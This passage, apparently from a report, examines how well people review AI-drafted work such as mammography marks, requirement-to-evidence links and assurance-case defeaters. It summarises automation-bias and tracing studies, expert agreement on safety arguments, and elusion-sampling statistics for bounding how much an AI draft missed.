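Language models raise a different form of the problem because they offer conclusions and reasons instead of marks on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One group received unaltered advice. The researchers planted serious errors in the other group's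 advice on three of the six cases, and that group reasoned less accurately.

Wrong advice can mislead people whether they think it comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about as much in both cases. A colleague's incomplete first draft might therefore narrow a reviewer's search much as an AI draft does.

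### The Swedish screening trial

A much larger study found that AI improved screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez adds that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

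The researchers also counted omissions by following the women after screening and recording interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

This result is compatible with the harm that Taib and colleagues found. In the flight simulator, students with the aid missed far more of the unannounced events and still did better overall. In Sweden, radiologists may likewise have missed more of the cancers that the AI failed to mark while catching many more of the rest, but the published totals do not separate the two groups. The reader experiments deliberately include a large share of machine failures, so they are good at detecting harm from those failures but poor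 at predicting the overall balance of benefit and harm. MASAI measured that balance for one AI system in one country's programme.

MASAI also differs from a review of proposals alone. It used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each examination and to mark suspicious areas, but at least one radiologist read every woman's images, including those with no marks. The equivalent of the usual review of an AI-drafted compliance mapping would be to show radiologists only the images the AI had marked and send every other woman home. MASAI did not test that arrangement, so its results do not support using it.

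The two workflows differ in large part because of the time it takes to review what the machine did not flag. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, according to AuntMinnie, readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no marks. A screening programme has time to do that for every woman, but at the same speed one reviewer would need almost 14,000 hours to check the 1,997,000 links that the machine did not propose in the compliance example.

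The kind of task may matter too. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a person can check quickly, such as a spot on an image, and helps less when checking a conclusion takes as much thought as reaching it. In one randomised trial of 50 doctors working through complex written cases, those with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 92%, so the doctors evidently made little use of what it could offer. Sánchez treats the explanation based on task type as an untested hypothesis, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement on patient care tasks. If the hypothesis is right, the Swedish result is a better guide to checking account inventories than to identifying hazards.

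### When reviewers reject correct proposals

A reviewer can also create an omission by deleting something the machine got right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using images and records from two London screening centres. They kept the original decision of each woman's first human reader and replaced the second reader with an AI system. Pairs of specialists then arbitrated. At one centre they reviewed cases in which the human and the AI disagreed, and at the other they reviewed every case that either had recommended calling back. The analysis covered 45,602 women, with 39 months of follow-up.

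The human reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration. For cancers found at the next screening, three years later, the figure fell from 34.0% to 8.1%. In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly recommended calling back a woman with cancer.

Some of these rejections were understandable. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who inspected the marked spot would have found nothing there. As their role required, the arbitrators also raised specificity, from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared many healthy women further tests. But much of the AI's extra detection was lost during the review, leaving a final sensitivity of 49.2%, close to the 48.0% that two human readers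 and arbitration achieved.

Readers may dismiss true alarms as well as false ones. This complicates one popular remedy for omissions, which is to have the machine propose more and let people discard the excess. AuntMinnie quotes Taib and colleagues as recommending that vendors reduce missed cancers first, because readers may dismiss false alarms. Readers also took longer on cases with more marks, needing 34 seconds for cases with four or more and 25 for cases with none.

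The share of proposals that reviewers approve is hard to interpret. Sánchez observes that reviewers who very rarely overrule a system may be accepting its output uncritically, but the system may also be accurate, the cases may be easy, or the workflow may leave no real opportunity to disagree. The same caution applies when a person approves actions that an AI agent proposes. An approval rate of 90% is reassuring only if someone knows which proposals deserved approval, for example because they planted some errors. Even then, the rate doesn't measure what the machine failed to propose.

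### Rare items and long lists

Even without a machine's suggestions, people miss a high proportion of rare targets in a visual search. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes this as the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew wide attention to it in 2005.

Reader experiments mostly remove this difficulty by including many more cancers than screening does. Two thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' set showed cancer, as did half of those in the 2004 set, whereas the Swedish radiologists detected five or six cancers per 1,000 women. Good links in an excluded pool can be rarer still. If the machine in the compliance example missed 2,700 of them, only about one in 740 links in the pool would be good. Matching documents to requirements is not a visual search, so the effect may differ in size. Still, people are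 generally bad at finding rare items, which is what a reviewer told to "look through the rest" has to do.

Researchers who compile systematic reviews face a similar task. They aim to gather all the studies on a question, and usually screen thousands of titles and abstracts to find a few dozen relevant studies. Active-learning software shortens the work by learning from the screener's decisions and moving the most promising references to the top, so that the screener can stop early. *Active Learning In Systematic Literature Screening* (Ringeval, Paré and colleagues, 2026) compared two such tools on a published review in which people had screened all 5,808 references and selected 28 studies.

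| Method | References screened | Time | Relevant studies found, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 5,808 | 1,018 minutes | 28 |
| ASReview | 746 | 92 minutes | 28 |
| Covidence | 505 | 53 minutes | 5 |

Both tools saved a great deal of time, and a screener who looked only at the references on the screen could not have told which one had failed. Covidence left 23 relevant studies among 5,303 unread references. That elusion rate of about 0.4% looks low, but Covidence had found only 5 of the 28 relevant studies, a recall of 18%. Ringeval and colleagues could calculate the recall only because people had already screened every reference, and they stress stopping rules and calibration for this reason. Their comparison covers a single review, and the 28 studies are only those that the human screeners found.

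### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

Skitka and colleagues tried several remedies in a second simulator experiment with 144 students. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. The researchers told some that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and fully explained to a third group both kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

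Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and neither a partner, nor training, nor the reminder significantly reduced these omissions. The full account of the errors did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six. The reminder failed because a "Verify" label can appear only where there is an instruction to verify. The full account's failure to reduce omissions is more troubling, because it included an explicit instruction to keep watching the gauges when the aid gave no alert. The result for pairs is also a poor sign for organisations that hope to catch omissions by adding a second signature, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve.

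Stronger warnings may do better. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told participants about the software's benefits or drawbacks before they searched for cancers. A mild message had no effect, but a more forceful warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, and a further experiment with rarer targets gave a similar result. Participants received the warning just before a short task, so its effect might wear off over months of routine review. The evidence on longer training is weaker. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had completed a course, and faulty advice still misled them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

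Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable for their decisions had no significant effect. However, pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this association after the event, and conscientious pilots may simply have been more careful to begin with. The pilots also tended to "remember" signals that would have justified their decisions but had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports checking the source files could be mistaken in the same way, so a record of which files the reviewer opened would be better evidence.

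Explanations seem even less suited to finding omissions. Sánchez reviews work suggesting that an explanation generated after a prediction can increase people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A drafting tool can also explain why it linked a test report to a requirement, but it does not normally give a reason for leaving out each of the other 1,997,000 possible links.

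The best-supported remedy is to have people search before they see the machine's output. Kunar compared software that marked images from the start with software that showed its marks only after the participant had searched. Showing the marks later reduced missed cancers overall and did not increase false alarms. In another version, participants could choose when to call up the marks, but few did. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-rays, gives the usual rationale that radiologists can carry out their habitual systematic search before they see the marks.

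Alberdi and colleagues had doubts about this remedy in 2009. Recording a provisional decision takes time, and time pressure causes people to cut a search short. The procedure may also leave the raised threshold unchanged if people keep their provisional judgments cautious because they know the software's marks are coming. It takes much more time for AI-drafted documents than for images. A first look at a mammogram takes seconds, whereas an engineer who lists a pump's hazards before opening the AI draft has to do much of the work the draft was supposed to save.

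Searching first also depends on people staying good at searching. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop.

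## How well experts check requirement links and safety arguments

Checking a compliance mapping is more like requirements tracing than like reading mammograms. In requirements tracing, engineers link each software requirement to the design elements, code or tests that implement or verify it. A tool can propose the links, and an analyst then accepts them, rejects them or adds others. Around 2010, Jane Hayes, Alex Dekhtyar, David Cuddeback and colleagues ran experiments to measure how analysts change the tables of proposed links they receive.

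### Correcting a table of links

*On Human Analyst Performance in Assisted Requirements Tracing*, by Dekhtyar, Dekhtyar and colleagues, reports results from 84 students at two American universities. The students worked on a small program that formats Java code, with 32 requirements and 17 tests. Of the 544 possible links between requirements and tests, 23 were correct according to an answer key that the researchers had agreed on link by link. Each student received a table of proposed links and had about an hour to remove wrong links and add missing ones. The researchers had chosen the precision and recall of each table in advance, with 50% as the boundary between low and high. The starting figures below are calculated from the final averages and the average changes.

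| Table supplied | Students | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low precision, low recall | 10 | 26% | 64% | 31% | 65% |
| Low precision, high recall | 26 | 32% | 53% | 72% | 61% |
| High precision, low recall | 14 | 76% | 61% | 29% | 53% |
| High precision, high recall | 34 | 75% | 73% | 72% | 64% |

Students who started with the worst tables more than doubled both measures, while those who started with the best made them slightly worse. The likely reason is that all the groups finished with similar results. Average final recall ranged only from 53% to 65%, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. *Automated Requirements Traceability* (Cuddeback, 2010), a thesis on 33 of these students, describes their final tables as converging on a "hot spot" of recall and precision. People who largely redo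 a table by their own judgement will move it towards their own level of accuracy, whether it started above or below that level.

The students also seemed to know roughly how many links there should be, which was 23. The averages imply that they cut the long tables in the second row from about 52 links to 26 and expanded the short ones in the third row from about 9 to 20. But a table of the right length can still contain the wrong links, and none of the 84 students recovered the correct table.

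The students departed from good proposals too readily, whereas automation bias in screening would suggest that they would follow the proposals too closely.

Fourteen students said they put most of their effort into checking the links they were given, which is how people usually review AI drafts. Their average recall fell from 69% to 45% because they rejected many true links. Among the 62 students who reported less of this checking, recall rose from 60% to 65%. The comparison relies on self-reports, and the researchers tested 11 such factors, so a single significant result could be due to chance. Effort spent searching for missing links made no significant difference to final recall. Still, the students together found all 23 true links.

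Professional analysts might do better than these students, who worked on one small, student-built program for extra credit that did not depend on the quality of their work. Previous tracing experience made no significant difference, but few of the students had much.

Taking longer may not help either. *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?* (2018) describes an earlier study in which analysts tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or reversed an earlier decision. That study was too small for statistical significance, and the slow decisions may have been about the hardest links.

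### Tracing with language models

No one seems to have repeated these experiments with tables drafted by a language model. Recent work on tracing mostly improves the proposed links and makes untested assumptions about how people check them. *TraceLLM* (2026) raises recall and relies on people to discard the false links during validation. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), a tool running on GPT-5 exceeded the highest recall that retrieval alone could reach, by 32.6 percentage points on one dataset and 24.9 on another. The paper treats the additional checking as extra human effort. The checking may also lower recall, since the students who received long tables with many false links lost 11 points of recall.

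The closest recent test of human checking had another purpose. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) asked a small GPT-5.4 model to write requirements for two existing programs, including some that the programs did not meet. Doctoral students then judged whether the code met each requirement, helped by another AI agent that pointed to the relevant lines. The students marked 73.8% of the supposedly unmet requirements as met.

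Korn and colleagues attribute this figure to the model, which they think often wrote requirements that the code did meet. That is plausible, but the study also used the evaluators' verdicts as its ground truth, so the figure can't show how often the agent's links led an evaluator to accept something false.

Audits of links often check whether the recorded links are correct, but not whether any are missing. For *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), annotators checked a random sample of 34 machine-extracted links that record changes between documents. They confirmed 25, found that four had a different relation and judged that five recorded no change. The paper states that nobody looked for links missing from the collection, and it gives no estimate of how many there are, so 25 out of 34 does not measure the quality of the whole collection.

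### Whether experts agree about safety arguments

A tracing experiment can at least use an answer key. For safety arguments, experts often disagree about what the key should contain.

Much of the evidence concerns defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two experts' ratings of machine-written defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the equipment that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN. The experts scored each defeater 0, 1 or 2 for how well it stated what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered.

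Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two experts agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each expert used each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Particle accelerator |
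|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where the problem lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The experts agreed least about why a defeater mattered, which is the question closest to whether the objection is a good one. For cruise control, they gave the same rating to 42 of 75 defeaters (56%). One expert gave the top rating 55 times and the other 50 times, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance.

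Kappa can be misleadingly low when most items fall into one category. For this reason, *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) relies mainly on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 would be about 0.44 on the same cruise control ratings, much higher than kappa, but the experts still disagreed on 33 of the 75 defeaters.

Experts can also disagree about whether something is missing. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five specialists reviewed 24 findings about a written specification for old business software. Most of the findings were that the specification omitted something the software did. All five reached a decision on 18 findings, but they were unanimous on only six. Pairs of specialists agreed 61% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.13. They disagreed about which behaviours of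 the old interface a modern specification should keep. When specialists disagree about what a document should contain, its measured recall depends on who counts the omissions.

Agreement is much higher when the question is easier. In *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024), two reviewers decided whether objections ("defeaters") from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, matched ones that people had written. They agreed with a kappa of 0.81. But they were comparing texts, so they could agree that two objections were the same without agreeing that either was valid.

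Experts who review a finished argument may also add very little to it. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) manually wrote a case with 105 defeaters for the accelerator's protection system and gave it to three senior CERN experts. The experts confirmed all 102 defeaters the team considered relevant and identified six more, which the paper reports as a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.94 (102/108).

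Only one of those six was entirely new. The team had already listed two in the document as irrelevant and written three as claims instead of doubts. The experts clearly read with care, since their comments led the team to reclassify 27 defeaters. But they saw the team's list before giving their own views, so the 0.94 reflects how little they added to it and may be a much weaker measure of how many doubts they would have raised without it.

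### Language models as reviewers

A company might use a second language model to catch what the first one missed. *LLMs as Judges* tested four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, on four assurance cases written by people. The models produced 960 reviews, each with a rating from 1 (correct) to 5 (badly flawed). The average ratings were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models rarely agreed on individual ratings (Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). Fleiss' kappa treats a 2 and a 3 as a complete disagreement, so it somewhat exaggerates how much the models differed.

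Some of the reviews were useful. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a safety case for an infusion pump claimed that the designers had dealt with overinfusion but gave no supporting evidence. This gap was visible in the text, like a requirement with no links. The models were less reliable at some mechanical checks. They sometimes failed to list every duplicated label, although they were told to, and they referred to elements that did not exist.

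In the study, one assessor scored all the models' reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness. A review could score well on all three and still omit the most serious flaw in the case. The study could not measure how many flaws the models missed, because no public answer key exists for these cases.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to make such assessment more consistent by training software on defeaters that the experts had agreed on. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. This training does not establish how the software should judge defeaters that the experts disagreed on. The method's "completeness" measure checks only that each defeater has all its parts, so it would not fall if the list lacked an important defeater.

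A reviewer that approves nearly everything can also score highly. *TVR* (2025) describes a test of older models on links between car requirements. Claude 2, a model from 2023, accepted 99.9% of the valid links but caught only 2.45% of the invalid ones. Its F1 score on valid links was still 95%, because few of the links were invalid.

A newer model did much better in *CXBench* (2026), which tests AI customer service agents in regulated industries. An expert and a GPT-5.6 model judged the same 120 records of agents' work. The model failed 87 records, and the expert agreed on 83. However, the expert also failed 10 of the 33 records that the model passed, so almost a third of the model's passes were wrong by the expert's standard. *CXBench* used only one expert for these labels and did not test whether another would agree. It also cautions that tracing each rule to a legal source does not prove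 that the set of rules is complete.

### Matching a human-written argument

Many tests of AI-drafted safety cases use a human-written case as the answer key. Graydon and Lehman call these "replication checks" in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a critique from NASA's Langley Research Center. Of the 14 works on language models and assurance cases they surveyed, six used such checks.

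Graydon and Lehman have two main objections. The human-written examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so a model might just reproduce text it was trained on. The examples were also small academic ones that omit much of what real safety work in aviation requires, so output that closely matches them would also be poor. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

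A close match does not show completeness either. A draft loses no marks for omitting a hazard that the human authors also overlooked, as with the late predictions missing from the hand-written Baidu case, and it gains none for including a real hazard that they missed. In Gohar and Lutz's study, GPT-3.5 failed to find 17 human-written defeaters, but when they asked it for more about a drone's battery, it produced five reasonable ones that were not in their answer key. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging interference, such as attacks by birds.

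A replication check is still useful for finding faults. If a draft lacks a hazard that a competent engineer wrote down, it has an omission that someone can fix. However, a high score is difficult to interpret.

High recall does not always mean that a machine-written assurance case resembles a human-written one. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, compared cases from GPT-4o with human-written ones. They paired human-written and machine-written elements one-to-one to maximize total similarity, and defined recall as the share of human-written elements with a partner. On one dataset, recall was 0.99 although the average similarity was only 0.04.

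The published formula sets no minimum similarity, so any two elements can be paired. The human-written cases in that dataset averaged 11.5 elements and the machine-written ones about 16, so nearly every human-written element could be paired with a machine-written one. In the other dataset, the machine-written cases were shorter than the human-written ones, and recall was 0.75. These figures largely reflect the relative length of the documents. Ikhwantri and Marijan found that the connections between elements matched less well, with a recall of 0.17 on the first dataset and 0.53 on the second.

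Graydon and Lehman also question the usual safeguard of having a person supervise the model. Supervising a draft is a different task from writing one, and they argue that researchers need to study how well people supervise. They suggest comparing AI tools with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

### When the reference reviewer is wrong

Measuring recall requires a reference reviewer, someone who decides which items belong. The reviewer's errors matter most when few of the items belong, as is the case among links a machine did not propose.

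In the compliance example, the machine proposed 3,000 links, reviewers accepted 2,700 and the excluded pool held 1,997,000. If 0.1% of the pool belongs in the mapping, the pool contains 1,997 missed links and recall is 2,700 / 4,697, or 57%. Suppose a reference reviewer then checks 3,000 links drawn at random from the pool. About three belong in the mapping and 2,997 do not.

A reviewer who recognises all three good links but also accepts 0.5% of the bad ones will report about 18 links as good, about 15 of them wrongly, despite being right about 99.5% of the sample. A reviewer who accepts no bad links but misses half of the good ones will usually report one or two, and has a one in eight chance of reporting none if the sample holds exactly three. The table shows averages, so it leaves out the further uncertainty from chance variation in which links are sampled.

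| Reference reviewer | Good links recognised | False finds | Apparent elusion rate | Estimated missed links | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 3 | 0 | 0.10% | 1,997 | 57% |
| Accepts 0.5% of wrong links | 3 | 15 | 0.60% | 11,982 | 18% |
| Overlooks half of good links | 1.5 | 0 | 0.05% | 999 | 73% |
| Does both | 1.5 | 15 | 0.55% | 10,984 | 20% |

False finds make the document look far less complete than it is. They waste effort, but people will probably notice the mistake when they try to add the 15 links to the mapping. Overlooked links make the document look more complete than it is, and nobody has a reason to look at them again. The two errors can also cancel out in the total. A reviewer who overlooked half of the good links and wrongly accepted 0.05% of the others would report about three links, which is the correct number, but half of them would be false.

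In principle, one can correct for known error rates. If the reviewer recognises a share *s* of good items and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the others, the apparent rate is *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate). Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (apparent rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With an apparent rate of 0.6%, *f* at 0.5% and *s* at 100%, this correction gives the true rate of 0.1%. Estimating *f* at 0.4% instead would double the result to 0.2%, and estimating it at 0.6% would reduce the result to about zero. To estimate *f* with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, the reviewer would have to judge about 20,000 links already known to be wrong. When prevalence is this low, reducing the errors usually makes more sense than correcting for them.

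The step that takes the least work is to have a second expert recheck every link the first one accepted. This covers only about 18 links and should remove most of the wrongly accepted ones, but it can't recover good links that the first expert rejected. To recover those, a second expert has to judge the whole sample without seeing the first one's verdicts, and a third then decides the cases on which they disagree. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* used this arrangement in a study involving 17,428 judgments, and the third reviewer also read the other two reviewers' reasons.

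Suppose each of the first two reviewers misses half of the good links and wrongly accepts 0.5% of the others, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 31 links, only one or two of them good. If the adjudicator decides all of these correctly, the final count of accepted links averages 2.3 and estimated recall is 64%, much closer to the true 57% than the 20% estimated using one such reviewer. The remaining error comes from the quarter of good links that both reviewers rejected, which the adjudicator never sees.

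Reviewers with the same training or assumptions will overlook more of the same links, so the gain will be smaller. Discussion before reviewers give their first verdicts has a similar effect. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case arguing that an AI model is unable to scheme against its developers. It recommends that review team members first read such a case independently, to avoid groupthink and help ensure complete coverage.

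Adjudication works best when one reviewer has made a mistake, but sometimes both have judged carefully by different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of AI safety testing in mental health, experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and their disagreements came from different clinical approaches. Averaging their scores would hide that difference, and another adjudicator might have decided the other way.

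Agreeing on a written rule about what belongs before anyone sees the sample can prevent some of these disputes, but people may still find the rule hard to apply. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, an annotator used a written rule to score 50 answers and agreed with the automatic scorer on only 35. The researchers checked the other 15 against the rule and found that it supported the scorer's result every time.

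## Sampling what the machine did not propose

In the compliance example, the reference reviewer judged 3,000 links drawn from the excluded pool. A sample of the machine's proposals, however large, could not have put a useful limit on how much the machine missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved this in July 2026 and also worked out roughly how many excluded items someone has to check to get such a limit. For a large compliance mapping the number is high, and most ways of lowering it weaken the claim about what the machine missed.

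### Two mappings that look the same

The proof compares a mapping that misses nothing with one in which every excluded link belongs. The second is not believable for a real mapping, but the same problem arises in a milder case where 2,700 of the excluded links belong, so recall is only 50%. The reviewers would have the same information as if none belonged, even if they also had the text of every evidence item and the machine's score for each of the 2,000,000 possible links. An upper limit on the number of missing links that is correct at least 95% of the time when 2,700 are missing must therefore be 2,700 or more at least 95% of the time when none are missing.

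Ruling out a recall of 50% requires evidence from another source. The machine's scores alone are not enough, because the proof holds even if the formula for the limit uses them.

### Drawing an elusion sample

A team can directly estimate how many links the draft missed by taking an elusion sample, which is a random sample of the excluded pool. The team first freezes the draft and writes down the sample size and the rule for deciding whether a pair belongs. A computer then lists every pair of a requirement and an evidence item, removes the 3,000 proposed pairs and picks the sample at random from the rest. An expert judges each sampled pair. The share of sampled pairs that belong is the estimated elusion rate, and multiplying it by the size of the pool gives the estimated number of missed links.

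The expert should not know which links the machine excluded, since knowing makes a quick "no" more likely. Grossman and Cormack therefore shuffle excluded documents together with accepted ones before review. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026), a guide for lawyers, adds a second pass in which the expert sees the original classifications and may change a verdict. It recommends logging every change. The log is important for an elusion sample because each find the expert withdraws lowers the estimate of what is missing.

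Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make two main assumptions. The first is that the expert's verdicts are correct, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. The second, which they stress most, is that nobody uses the sample to shape the draft it certifies. Suppose a team checks 3,000 excluded links, finds three that belong, and adjusts the machine's instructions until it proposes all three. If the team then counts the same sample as clean, the formula gives a limit of about 1,990 missed links, down from about 5,150 with the three finds, even though the team may have fixed little beyond those three. The team can use the finds to improve the draft, but it then needs a fresh sample to certify the new version. This applies even if the team learns only that the first draft failed, because that too is information from the sample. Drawing fresh samples until one happens to pass creates a further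 problem of repeated testing.

Philip Favro's 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a patent case about fans, describes the procedure in use. Deal Genius searched its email with agreed terms and handed over 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the excluded pool and found two more that were relevant, an elusion rate of 0.08%. A further search of the pool, with a term O2COOL proposed, returned 28 more documents, all relevant, and none of them had been in the sample.

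After that search, Deal Genius reported that the pool had grown to 662,502 documents. Favro, whom the court had appointed to settle such disputes, applied the elusion rate to this larger pool and estimated that it held about 530 relevant documents. He also doubted the sample's reliability because of the 28 documents. However, the sample covered only 0.4% of the original pool, so even a perfectly drawn one would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time. The sample was already evidence of a problem, since finding two relevant documents in 2,397 is compatible with as many as 1,700 in a pool of 662,502. It could not show where they were, but the targeted search found some of them.

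### What a clean sample supports

The calculation is simplest when the expert finds nothing. If a share *p* of the pool belongs in the mapping, a link drawn at random does not belong with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent draws all fail to find one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

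The upper limit on the elusion rate is the highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for a large sample of *n* items the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. By this rule, 300 clean checks give a limit of 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. For 1,600 clean checks, the rule gives 0.19%, while Grossman and Cormack give 0.23%. Their figure is higher because it matches a two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.

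The formula assumes that each draw leaves the pool unchanged. A real sample does not pick the same link twice, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. If the pool has *N*₀ links, of which *m* belong, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is

C(*N*₀ − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*₀, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The limit is the largest *m* for which this chance is still at least 5%.

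The correction can be large for a small collection. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies the same distribution to shipments of live animals. In its example, three of 100 salamanders are infected, and an inspector with a perfect test would have to sample 63 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. The simpler formula gives 99. For the 1,997,000 excluded links, the correction makes little difference. A clean sample of 3,000 allows for up to 1,993 missed links by the simple formula and 1,991 by the exact one.

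With 2,700 accepted links, 1,991 missed ones would mean a recall of 2,700 / 4,691, or about 58%. The exact calculation for other sample sizes gives these results:

| Excluded links checked, none belonging | Most missed links the result allows | Lowest recall it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 19,840 | 12% |
| 3,000 | 1,991 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 596 | 82% |
| 19,800 | 300 | 90% |
| 41,400 | 142 | 95% |

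So a claim of 90% recall requires about 20,000 clean checks. At 25 seconds a link, the time readers spent on each unmarked mammogram, these would take almost 140 hours, and comparing a test report with a requirement probably takes longer. The figures also depend on the 2,700 accepted links being correct and the 300 rejected ones being wrong, although reviewers make both kinds of error.

The cost depends mainly on how large the pool is compared with what the machine found. To support a recall of *R*, the number of clean checks is roughly

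*n* ≈ 3 × (excluded items / good items found) × *R* / (1 − *R*)

The compliance example has about 740 excluded links for each accepted one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an easier case, in which a machine selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. An expert checks 300 excluded sentences and finds none relevant, then checks 500 selected ones and finds 100 relevant. These 800 checks support a recall of at least 85%, because there are at most about 14 excluded sentences for every relevant sentence the machine selected.

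A standard sample size borrowed from another field can therefore be far too small. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, describe an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate an elusion rate to within two percentage points. In the compliance example, two percentage points of the excluded pool is almost 40,000 links, about 15 times as many as the mapping contains. A sample of 2,399 with no missed links gives a tighter bound than that, but recall could still be as low as 52%.

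### When the sample is not clean

Finding one good link in the sample of 3,000 raises the upper limit on missed links from 1,991 to about 3,150 and lowers the minimum recall to 46%. Finding two raises the limit to about 4,200 and lowers the minimum recall to 39%.

A sample of 19,800 checks is therefore risky even for a good draft. If the machine missed 200 links, its recall is 93%, above the 90% target. But the sample would have about an 86% chance of including at least one of those links, and the result would then no longer support 90% recall. For the sample to have about a three in four chance of including no missed links, the machine could miss only 30, a recall of 99%. A team that expects to find some missed links can plan a larger sample from the start. About 31,300 checks would support 90% recall if the team found one missed link, and about 41,500 if it found two.

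A low elusion rate can also hide great uncertainty about recall when the sample does contain relevant documents. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review software company Relativity, give an example with 500,000 documents, of which an earlier sample suggested that 10,000 are relevant. The software excludes 491,500 documents, and a check of 1,500 of these finds ten relevant ones. The elusion rate is only 0.67%, but this implies about 3,290 missed documents and a recall of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow because it treats the estimate of 10,000 relevant documents as exact.

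A precise estimate takes many more checks than a limit. According to Yang and colleagues, estimating recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample of the collection that contains about 385 relevant items. If 1% of the collection is relevant, that takes about 38,500 checks. In the compliance example with 300 missed links, only 0.15% of the possible links belong in the mapping, so the estimate would take about 257,000 checks.

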